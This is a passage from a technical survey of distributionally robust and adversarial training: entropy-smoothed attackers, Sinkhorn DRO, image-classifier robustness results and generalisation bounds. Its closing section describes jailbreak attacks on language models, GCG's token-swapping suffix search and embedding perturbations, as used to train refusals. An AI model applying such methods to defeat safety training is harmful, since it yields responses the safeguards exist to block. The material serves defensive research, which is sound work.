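2. Weight the perturbed copies of each example by $e^{\text{loss}/\tau_k}$ and compute the weighted average gradient.
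3. Take a gradient step, then project the parameters onto a fixed, bounded convex set.

If the loss varies by at most $\Delta$, the schedule must satisfy

$$\tau_k\to0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{e^{\Delta/\tau_k}}{\sqrt{N_k}}\to0.$$

Piat and colleagues prove that every limit point of the parameters is a stationary point of the original, unsmoothed problem, provided the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters or concave in the input, so it covers smooth neural networks.

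The schedule lowers the temperature very slowly. Setting $\tau=3\Delta/\log N$ satisfies the condition, but halving the temperature then requires squaring the number of draws. With $\Delta=1$, a million draws per step allow a temperature of 0.22, and $10^{12}$ draws allow 0.11. Piat and colleagues' bound on the smoothing error in $d$ dimensions is $d\tau\log(1/\tau)$ plus a term for how fast the loss varies. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\tau=0.11$, the first term alone is over 700.

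The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a single bound on the distance between the smoothed gradient and a gradient of the true maximum holds for all parameters. Tam Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, points out that no such uniform bound can hold in general. For example, if two equally weighted attacks have losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the true maximum is $|\theta|$, which has slope 1 for every positive $\theta$. The smoothed maximum has slope $\tanh(\theta/\tau)$, which is 0.46 at $\theta=\tau/2$ however low the temperature $\tau$ is.

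Le proves the weaker result that the smoothed gradient is close to a valid gradient at some nearby parameter. In the example, 0.46 is a valid subgradient of $|\theta|$ at 0, only $\tau/2$ away. This should be enough to repair the convergence proof, which depends only on where the gradients end up as the parameters approach a limit.

Le also analyses a schedule for Wasserstein DRO in which the temperature falls like $1/k$ and the step size like $1/\sqrt k$. For losses that are convex in the parameters, the gap to the best objective value after $K$ steps is of order $\log K/\sqrt K$, plus the tolerated sampling error. The analysis assumes a squared-distance cost and a multiplier $\lambda$ that stays above a positive minimum. It gives no practical rule for choosing the number of draws, which would grow exponentially with $k$ under the worst-case bound.

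In their experiments, Piat and colleagues replaced their schedule with a fixed temperature of 0.0001 and a single set of perturbations, drawn at the start and reused for every example and every step. The paper gives the number of draws as 500,000 in one place and 150,000 in another. The task was to identify the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from eight features of the page layout. They chose it partly because sampling in eight dimensions is computationally manageable.

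The resulting networks were about as robust as networks trained with 40-step PGD. Smoothing gave slightly better accuracy on clean data at moderate radii, and PGD training gave slightly better accuracy under PGD attack. At the largest radius, smoothed training took 11 hours and PGD training took 47 minutes on the same type of processor.

At that temperature the entropy term hardly matters. A perturbation whose loss is 0.001 below the highest gets a weight smaller by a factor of $e^{10}$, so the method is nearly the same as training on the worst of $N$ random draws. Piat and colleagues reject that simpler method in their theory because its error in $d$ dimensions shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$. In eight dimensions, halving this error takes 256 times as many draws.

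### Why a smoothed loss is not a certificate

A certificate has to be an upper bound on the loss under attack. The smoothed maximum over a fixed ball is a lower bound, because a softened average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Sampling lowers it again, because of the bias described earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sampled value}]\le\text{smoothed value}\le\text{true maximum}.$$

In the two-level image example, any feasible number of draws gives an estimate of 0, although the true worst-case loss is 1. Replacing the average with a sum gives an upper bound, but only for the sampled attacks.

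One could add the smoothing error back. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance and the ball has diameter $D$, the argument behind Azizian and colleagues' bound gives, for any $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{true maximum}\le\text{smoothed value}+\tau d\log\frac1s+\Lambda Ds.$$

This is a valid certificate if we know $\Lambda$ and the exact smoothed value. For an image-sized network, we have to estimate the smoothed value by sampling, and the estimate is likely to be too low.

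Piat and colleagues also substitute the pointwise problem for Wasserstein DRO with the same radius. For suitably continuous losses, they show that the two values differ by at most a constant times the radius. The pointwise value is again the lower, so it doesn't certify robustness against a distributional attacker either.

### What each method costs

The table compares the work needed to attack one training example before one update of the model. A gradient step means one forward and one backward pass through the network.

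| Method | Work per example | Parallel? | When the theory guarantees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 to 40 gradient steps | No | No general guarantee |
| Penalised ascent | About 15 gradient steps | No | The price $\lambda$ exceeds the curvature of the loss |
| Reference sampling | $N$ passes through the network | Yes | $N$ is much larger than $1/C$ |
| Langevin dynamics | 10 or more noisy gradient steps | No | After a number of steps that can grow exponentially as the temperature falls |
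| Sinkhorn scaling, $n$ sources and targets | Two multiplications by an $n\times n$ matrix per round | Within a round | At any positive temperature, with more rounds as it falls |

Sinkhorn scaling needs no passes through the network, but it solves a different problem, in which both distributions are known.

For neural networks, the entropy term saves no computation compared with PGD, because a Langevin step requires the same computation as a PGD step, plus generating some random numbers.

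Reference sampling requires far more computation, but on modern hardware the running time increases much less. Even with the smaller figure of 150,000 draws, Piat and colleagues' method made about 3,700 times as many passes as 40-step PGD but took only 14 times as long. Their network was small, however, and a large image classifier would leave the hardware much less spare capacity.

The clear savings are in transport between two known distributions. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, analysed $n$ sources and $n$ targets with costs of at most 1. They get within $\delta$ of the minimum transport cost in three stages:

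1. Set the temperature to $\delta/(4\log n)$.
2. Run Sinkhorn scaling until the row and column sums are nearly right.
3. Trim any excess mass and reassign it, so that the sums are exact.

The entropy of a plan with $n^2$ routes lies between 0 and $2\log n$, so the entropy term raises the transport cost by at most $2\tau\log n=\delta/2$. The total running time is of order $n^2\log n/\delta^3$, which is nearly linear in the size of the input because the cost matrix has $n^2$ entries. Exact solvers typically take time of order $n^3\log n$.

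For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and $\delta=0.1$, the required temperature is about 0.004, far above the 0.0000235 in the attack calculation. It is higher because the error here depends on the logarithm of the number of points, whereas the attacker searches a continuous space with 3,072 dimensions.

Dimension matters again when the distributions are continuous. *On the potential benefits of entropic regularization for smoothing Wasserstein estimators* (2022) studies fitting a model distribution to $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, where the smoothing error at temperature $\tau$ is of order $d\tau\log(1/\tau)$. Setting $\tau = n^{-1/(2\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2)}$ balances this error against the sampling error. With 10,000 samples, this temperature is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.997 in 3,072.

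### Overflow and slow convergence

Low temperatures also strain computer arithmetic. Double precision cannot represent numbers above about $e^{709}$, and single precision stops near $e^{88}$. A loss of 1 at $\tau=0.001$ produces $e^{1000}$, which overflows. The remedy is to subtract the largest loss before taking exponentials:

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_je^{f_j/\tau}\Big)=f_{\max}+\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_je^{(f_j-f_{\max})/\tau}\Big).$$

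After this shift, the largest exponential is exactly 1, and any term that rounds to zero is negligible. For three attacks with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the shifted formula gives the correct value of 0.9989 at $\tau=0.001$. The same shift stabilises the Gibbs weights. It does not reduce sampling error, so an estimate evaluated to full precision can still be too inaccurate to use.

Sinkhorn scaling has the opposite trouble, because entries of $e^{-C_{ij}/\tau}$ round to zero. The log-domain version stores $g_i=\tau\log u_i$ and $h_j=\tau\log v_j$ and updates them directly:

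$$g_i\leftarrow\tau\log a_i-\tau\log\sum_je^{(h_j-C_{ij})/\tau},$$

with the matching update for $h_j$. Each sum uses the same subtraction trick. The price is speed, since every update computes fresh exponentials where the ordinary version only multiplies by a fixed matrix.

The log-domain version can solve the earlier two-by-two example at $\tau=0.001$, where ordinary scaling never converges, but it needs about 2,500 rounds. This is because the difference $h_2-h_1$ must rise from 0 to almost 1 before any mass crosses over, and each round adds only $\tau\log1.5\approx0.0004$.

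Annealing, which starts at a high temperature and halves it repeatedly, helps a great deal here because each solve can start from the previous solution. The final difference is 0.9968 at $\tau=0.002$ and 0.9984 at $\tau=0.001$, so the second solve needs only about four rounds to raise it from the first value to the second.

### Choosing the temperature, price and budget

No formula gives the best temperature. Wang and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. They consider a rule from density estimation, in which the temperature shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, but warn that a good density estimate may not give the best decisions.

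The parameters also interact, because the effective temperature in Sinkhorn DRO is $\lambda\tau$ and the ambiguity set depends on both $\tau$ and $\rho$. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted the budget $\rho$ when they plotted worst-case distributions at different temperatures, so that the optimal $\lambda$ was always 5.

*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes two equivalent ways to tune the model, either over $\rho$ and $\tau$ or over $\lambda$ and $\tau$. For a given budget $\rho$, one can find $\lambda$ by bisection, and Le gives an upper limit on the search. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the dual objective is at least $\lambda\rho$ for any $\lambda$ and at most $M$ at $\lambda=0$, so the optimal $\lambda$ is at most $M/\rho$. In the earlier three-point margin example, with a budget of 0.3, this limit is 3.3 and the optimal $\lambda$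 was 1.1.

Comparisons between methods require attacks of similar size. For the image experiments in *Iterative Sampling Methods*, Jie Wang tuned both Sinkhorn and Wasserstein DRO so that the $\ell_2$ norm of the training perturbations was at most 4% of that of the average image.

For methods that weight random draws, the effective sample size $1/\sum_jw_j^2$ is a useful check on the temperature. With weights of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, it is 2.6 out of a possible 3. A value near 1 means the method is picking the worst draw, and a value near the number of draws means it is averaging over random noise. A value in between suggests the temperature is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the draws include any strong attacks.

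Held-out data can help in choosing the budget when the concern is sampling error or natural drift. They are poorly suited to choosing it for deliberate attacks, because clean validation data usually favour a small budget or none. For such attacks, the radius or budget has to be based on an assumption about what the attacker can do, and the temperature should be tuned on validation data under a strong attack that does not use the same smoothing.

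## Are image classifiers trained against worst-case distributions more robust?

Image classifiers trained against worst-case distributions are somewhat more robust, but most of the measured gains are small. Under AutoAttack, distributional training usually scores within three percentage points of comparable adversarial training, and sometimes slightly below it. A few papers report larger gains, but their baselines look weak. Gains against distributional attacks reach almost ten points, but those tests used the same kind of attack as the training.

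Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The WRN-94-16 network in Le and colleagues' tests kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius, while most of the networks trained for the comparisons below score between 42% and 52%.

### A soft edge for the ball

Sinha and colleagues' penalised training did worse than PGD training against large $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, tried to close this gap by building on the best pointwise methods of the time. Their framework, UDR, covers PGD training, TRADES and MART. (MART is a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on images the network is unsure about.)

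The TRADES loss compares the network's predictions on the original and the perturbed image, but an ordinary data item contains only one image. Bui and colleagues therefore duplicate the input, making each item $(x,x,y)$, and assign an infinite transport cost to any change in the second copy or the label. The attacker can then move only the first copy. If moves beyond the radius also have infinite cost, DRO with this loss is exactly TRADES, by the equivalence explained earlier.

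The new methods come from replacing the infinite cost with a steep one, so that the attacker may leave the ball if a very damaging position lies just outside. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the cost and the algorithm. The cost equals the distance $d$ up to $r$ and $r+(d-r)/s$ beyond it, where a small $s$ makes the slope steep. Each training step then works as follows:

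1. Start each image at a random position in its ball.
2. Take a gradient-sign step uphill, then a step back in proportion to $\lambda$ times the gradient of the cost. Repeat, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost in the batch is above $r$, and lower it if the average is below $r$.
4. Update the network on the attacked images.

Step 3 learns the price during training, whereas Sinha and colleagues fixed it in advance.

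Estimates of the benefit differ widely. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, list 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD training and 48.4% for its UDR version, a gain of 5.9 points. However, they ran the UDR code themselves and copied the PGD figure from Bui and colleagues' paper. Liu and colleagues trained both, with three random seeds each, and got 41.6% for PGD and 42.8% for UDR. In Birrell and Ebrahimi's table, the UDR versions of TRADES and MART beat the originals by 0.8 and 0.9 points. A gain of about one point is therefore more believable than a gain of six.

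### Extra weight for the most vulnerable images

A transport ball lets the attacker move images but not change how often each one appears. A KL ball does the opposite. Birrell and Ebrahimi combine them in a family of methods called ARMOR, where the distance from the data to $Q$ is the cheapest way of first reweighting the data into some distribution $\eta$ and then transporting $\eta$ to $Q$:

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)=\min_\eta\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,\hat P_n)+W_c(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

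Let $\phi_\lambda(z_i)=\max_z[f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)]$ be the inner maximum from the transport dual. The worst-case loss over a ball of size $\rho$ in the new distance is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\phi_\lambda(z_i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This is the same log-average-exponential formula as in Sinkhorn DRO, except that the average runs over the images in the dataset instead of the possible perturbations of one image. Here the attacker moves each image to a single position, as in unregularised DRO, and then gives image $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_\lambda(z_i)/\lambda}$.

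The weights depend on the choice of divergence. Suppose three images have $\phi_\lambda$ values of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5, and $\lambda=0.5$. Relative entropy gives them weights of 0.05, 0.26 and 0.69. The quadratic divergence $f(t)=(t^2-1)/2$ gives them weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the easiest image doesn't affect training until its loss rises again. The computation hardly changes, because the method adds at most two parameters to the millions that training already adjusts.

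On MNIST, ARMOR raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 97.1% with PGD training to as much as 98.1%. The table gives accuracy (%) on the harder datasets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.4 | 42.5 | 72.4 | 39.3 |
| UDR | 81.7 | 48.4 | 73.5 | 41.9 |
| ARMOR-UDR | 80.3 | 48.6 | 70.5 | 43.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 | 49.1 | 68.1 | 46.7 |
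| UDR-TRADES | 84.4 | 49.9 | 69.6 | 47.8 |
| ARMOR-TRADES | 80.8 | 51.8 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 | 48.2 | 68.1 | 44.8 |
| UDR-MART | 80.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| ARMOR-MART | 81.0 | 50.6 | 65.5 | 50.2 |

ARMOR-TRADES keeps the hard radius of TRADES, so comparing those two rows isolates the effect of reweighting. On CIFAR-10, reweighting adds 2.7 points under AutoAttack with no loss of clean accuracy. For MART, it adds 2.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.9. For UDR, it adds only 0.2 points.

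The table gives one figure per method, without error bars. In Liu and colleagues' repeated runs, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The gains for TRADES and MART are therefore probably larger than the variation between random seeds, but the gain for UDR may not be. The baselines for TRADES and MART are copied from the earlier paper, so differences in tuning could explain part of the improvement.

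The CIFAR-100 results probably come from a radius smaller than 8/255. Plain PGD training scores 39.3% in those results, about the same as a leading RobustBench network in Le and colleagues' tests at 8/255. Liu and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 never exceeded 29.4% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, even under a weaker attack.

### Entropy-smoothed attackers

The image tests of Sinkhorn DRO described earlier used either linear classifiers on fixed features or small networks under PGD attacks.

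Wang and colleagues also trained whole networks with the variant that keeps a hard radius on each image. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and two datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters). They compared this method with ordinary training and with training on one-step and 15-step gradient attacks, and tested all the networks against 15-step PGD and random noise. The smoothed method had the lowest error rates, most clearly under large perturbations.

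This is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker, because the datasets are easy, the test attack is short, and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack. The training attack was also very mild, with a radius of 0.45, a temperature of 0.9, and at most 128 random draws per estimate from a 784-dimensional ball. According to the calculations in the previous section, that is close to training on random noise. Either noise is a surprisingly good defence on these datasets, or the gradient-based baselines were poorly tuned.

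*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* runs a harder test, attacking whole networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1/2. It introduces the last two methods in the table. "Corrupted" is the average accuracy on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. CIFAR-10.1 is a separately collected test set with the same ten classes.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corrupted | Training time (s) |
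|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | – |
| Adversarial, hard radius | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Penalised ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 80.20 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Unrestricted attack network | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 80.01 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
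| Convex attack network | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Sinkhorn DRO scored 0.65 points below ordinary adversarial training and took more than nine times as long. Another entropy-regularised method, which draws its samples differently, scored 50.37%, almost the same as adversarial training. So entropy regularisation did not improve pointwise robustness here.

### Attacks that waste no transport

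The two new methods in that table rely on the best penalised attack being "cyclically monotone", which means that no exchange of destinations, among any number of points, can lower its total cost. Suppose an attacker moves data points at 0 and 1 to 3 and 2, with squared distance as the cost. The moves cost $9+1=10$. Exchanging the destinations lowers the cost to $4+4=8$ and leaves the final distribution, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The best attack is always cyclically monotone, because otherwise the attacker could improve it with such an exchange.

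Running gradient ascent separately on each point does not guarantee the lowest transport cost. Points on a line stay in order if their steps are small enough, but in two dimensions they can cross. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* gives an example in which two points climb different peaks, although exchanging their destinations would lower the transport cost.

Multi-start particle ascent fixes this by sharing candidates within a batch. It repeatedly gives each image the best candidate that any image in the batch has found, accounting for transport cost, and then improves every candidate by gradient ascent. The convex attack network instead relies on the theorem that the gradient of a convex function is always cyclically monotone, so the method trains a network whose output is convex in its input and uses the gradient of that output as the attacked image.

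These methods beat adversarial training by 4.2 and 7.5 points under AutoAttack. However, the adversarially trained baseline reached only 50.3% accuracy, while leading RobustBench networks averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at the same $\ell_2$ radius in Bai and colleagues' 2023 tests. The paper does not aim for a state-of-the-art training recipe, and it is unclear whether the gain would persist with one.

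The explanation for the gain is also doubtful. Exchanging destinations cannot save anything if every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Two CIFAR-10 images whose values typically differ by 0.1 are about 5.5 apart, eleven times the test radius. By the paper's own measurement, the average squared distance that penalised ascent wasted was 0.0008, while a single move of length 1/2 has a squared distance of 0.25. Something else about the new attackers may matter more. The convex network, for example, uses one smooth map for all images, so it has to move similar images in similar ways. (Using a network is not enough on its own, because the unrestricted attack network did worst of all the robust methods.)

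The gap between PGD and AutoAttack for the convex network is only 0.4 points, which is good evidence that the network's robustness to PGD isn't merely due to obscured gradients. The small gap does not certify robustness, though, as the paper suggests, because AutoAttack is only a collection of attacks.

Protection against deliberate attacks did not consistently extend to natural changes in images. On CIFAR-10.1, every robust method was at least 4.5 points less accurate than ordinary training. On corrupted images, the two new methods were slightly more accurate than ordinary training, and the others in the table were less accurate.

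### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

None of these tests measures resistance to the distributional attacker, who has one budget for the whole dataset. In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained classifiers directly against this attacker by replacing the pointwise attack in TRADES with W-PGD at $p=2$.

The shared budget is awkward for training in batches, because how much of it one image should get depends on all the others. Their solution uses the sensitivity $\Upsilon$ from their earlier work, the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget. At each step they estimate $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set and compute the same quantity, $\Upsilon_B$, for the current batch. The batch then gets a budget of $\delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$. With $\delta = 8/255$, a batch 1.5 times as sensitive as average gets 12/255.

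They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after:

| Network and its extra training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES (2019), none | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| WRN-34-10 (2024), none | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
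| WRN-28-10 (2020), extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| WRN-28-10 (2023), 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Another WRN-28-10 (2023), 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks became more robust to the distributional attack. The two trained without extra data gained 7.5 and 9.7 points, and also improved against pointwise attacks. The other three gained 1.2 to 4.9 points but lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of pointwise accuracy. Bai and colleagues describe pointwise robustness as maintained overall, which overstates the result for those three. They suggest that the losses come from fine-tuning on the original images alone, and that training from scratch against both attackers might avoid them.

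Extra data seems to matter much more than the choice of attacker. Before fine-tuning, the networks trained with extra synthetic images were 10 to 14 points more accurate under the pointwise attack than those trained without extra data, although the two groups also differed in architecture and training time.

The distributional gains may not persist against stronger attacks. Bai and colleagues trained and tested with the same 20-step W-PGD, and the search by Le and colleagues described earlier finds much stronger attacks. The pointwise tests also used a 20-step attack rather than AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues compared each network with its original version, not with one given 20 more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

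### Robust overfitting

A network that resists attacks on its training images can still fail when new images are attacked. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines, a pattern called robust overfitting. Common remedies for overfitting, such as weight penalties and data augmentation, worked no better than stopping training at the peak.

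Liu and colleagues show that distributional training doesn't avoid the problem, even though it prepares a model for distributions other than the sample. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the robust accuracy of a UDR-trained ResNet-18 fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.6% after 200 epochs. They attribute this drop to sampling error, because the transport ball allows for moved images but not for a sample that contains too many images of one kind and too few of another.

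Their remedy, statistically robust Wasserstein DRO, adds a second kind of uncertainty. The attacker first moves the data to some $Q'$ within the transport budget, then chooses any final distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma$. Because $Q'$ is the first argument of the relative entropy, $Q$ can put probability on inputs that $Q'$ leaves out, but it cannot give zero probability to anything $Q'$ includes. ARMOR also combines transport and reweighting, but with the arguments reversed.

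In practice the algorithm only reweights the attacked images in each batch. It finds the weights $p_i$ that maximise the average loss subject to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1}{n\,p_i}\le\gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the batch. With two images and $\gamma=0.1$, the setting in their main experiments, the most unequal weights allowed are 0.71 and 0.29.

The table gives accuracy (%) for ResNet-18 networks. "Holistic robust" is an earlier method that combines relative entropy with a different limit on movement.

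| Training method | Clean | PGD, best epoch | PGD, last epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 | 41.62 |
| UDR | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 | 42.81 |
| Holistic robust | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 | 41.99 |
| Statistically robust | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 | 44.06 |

The statistically robust method cut the decline from 6.6 points to 3.4 and had the best accuracy at the end of training. But ordinary PGD training does better with early stopping, since its accuracy peaked at 52.9%, compared with 52.0% for the statistically robust method. The pattern was the same for a WRN-28-10 network, where the peaks were 55.6% and 53.9%. Liu and colleagues chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, but choosing it with a separate validation set would work nearly as well.

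A larger $\gamma$ reduces overfitting further but lowers clean accuracy, to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$. On CIFAR-100, the method reduced the decline only from 7.3 to 5.9 points.

### Do the guarantees apply to deep networks?

Liu and colleagues prove that their training loss bounds the loss on unseen data under attack. Let $r$ be the attacker's radius and train with a transport budget of $r+\sigma$. For $p=1$, the probability that the bound holds for every network at once is at least

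$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4s\Big)^{m},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma}{D+1},$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set, $D$ is the diameter of the data space and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $s$ needed to cover it.

Dividing the data space into small cells shows why $m$ appears. Moving the sample points within each cell can make them match the true distribution there, at a transport cost no larger than the size of a cell. The sample may still have the wrong share of its points in each cell, and reweighting corrects that. More cells mean more shares to estimate, so the guarantee needs more data.

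Images cannot meet this condition. CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images. Suppose $\gamma=0.1$ and the extra budget is a generous $\sigma=8/255$. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so $D=1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ distance and $s=4/255$. Then $\gamma n=5{,}000$ and $\log(4/s)\approx5.54$, so the probability is positive only if $m$ is at most 902. This means every possible image would have to be within 4/255, at every pixel, of one of about 900 images.

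Liu and colleagues reply that real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 26-dimensional unit cube takes about $10^{39}$ such balls. The theorem helps motivate the method but gives no guarantee for these networks.

Tam Le and Jérôme Malick avoid covering the data space in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. They require only that the worst-case loss on the sample be at least the true expected loss, not that the ambiguity set contain the true distribution. An average of $n$ losses typically differs from its expectation by order $1/\sqrt n$, and enlarging a small transport ball usually raises the worst-case loss roughly in proportion. A ball whose size shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ can therefore be large enough, whatever the dimension of the images. Their theorem covers networks with ReLU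 units and assumes a bounded data space, which pixel values satisfy. But the constants depend on the complexity of the class of networks and can be very large for deep ones.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show why the radius should shrink when sampling error is the only concern. For squared error and any $p$ from 2 to infinity, they bound the average squared error of the model's predictions on clean inputs by

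$$6\,\nu\,\delta\,\|\theta^*\|_*+2\,\delta^2\,\|\theta^*\|_*^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector and $\nu$ is the typical size of the noise. The radius $\delta$ must exceed a threshold that falls like $1/\sqrt n$ under standard assumptions and does not depend on the noise level. With $\nu=\|\theta^*\|_*=1$, the bound is 0.62 at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.06 at $\delta=0.01$. Reducing the radius tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. If $\delta$ stays at 0.1, the bound stays at 0.62 however much data there is.

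A defender can't shrink the radius in this way, because the attacker's strength does not depend on the size of the training set. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, therefore keep it fixed. Let $V(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss over a transport ball around the true distribution, and let $\hat\theta$ be the model that training finds. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

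$$V(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta V(\theta)+4D_n+e+t$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-t^2n/2}-q$. Here $e$ is how far training may end from the best possible value on the sample, and $q$ is the probability that it ends farther away than that. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class of models and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under suitable conditions.

The bound does not depend on the size of the transport ball, and it also covers soft-edged balls like those in UDR. A similar theorem, for classification only, covers the worst-case value in ARMOR's combination of transport and reweighting. Both results guarantee less than a certificate does, because the best model in the class may itself have a high worst-case loss.

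With 50,000 images and $t=0.02$, the first failure term is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, so an unlucky sample is not the main concern. The bound is too large to be useful because of $D_n$. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a rough count that treats each as a free parameter gives $4D_n\approx630$, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Counting arguments give similarly useless bounds for ordinary deep learning, and Birrell and Shen point out that moving to robust training makes their bound only slightly worse. The theorem therefore cannot explain why robust accuracy declines late in training.

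Some of the other assumptions are easier to meet. The loss must be bounded, which clipping achieves for cross-entropy. It must also change at a limited rate as the input changes. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* cites upper bounds of around $10^6$ on that rate for AlexNet, an early image network, but the rate appears only inside a logarithm in Birrell and Shen's bound.

For the entropy-smoothed attacker with a hard radius, Wang and colleagues derive a bound that grows with the product of the layers' norms and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It applies to the smoothed risk, which is lower than the true adversarial risk. At the temperature used in their image experiments, the two risks could differ greatly.

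## How is the framework used to train language models?

A language model reads its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by a hundredth, but can change a prompt only by adding, deleting or replacing whole tokens. The attacker also has a different goal, which is to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce a harmful response it would normally refuse. A jailbreak works just as well if it looks nothing like the original request.

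Searching through token sequences takes a lot of computation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in the string to improve it. R2D2, a method that trains on GCG attacks, makes about 2,570 passes through the model to compute a single attack.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into a vector of numbers, the token's embedding. Vectors can change by small amounts, so gradient attacks work on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method, CAT, on this idea. For a harmful prompt $x$, they add a perturbation of length at most $r$ to each token's embedding. Ten signed-gradient steps choose the perturbations that make a particular harmful response $y^-$ more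 likely, much as in PGD. The radius $r$ is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Training then minimises

$$L=\log p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta),$$

where $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $y^+$ is a refusal. CAT also trains on ordinary chats so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO leaves out the chats and limits how far the model's preference for the refusal can move from that of the original model.

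One attack takes 20 passes. An update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

The perturbed vectors usually match no token, so nobody could type these attacks into a chat window, but training on them still helps against attacks that people can type. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, though the reported p-value implies that they compared only four models. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems. They prove an upper bound on the error under input attacks. The bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows, but it includes a constant term.

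In their experiments, CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also made the model much less useful. The share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 91% to 16%.

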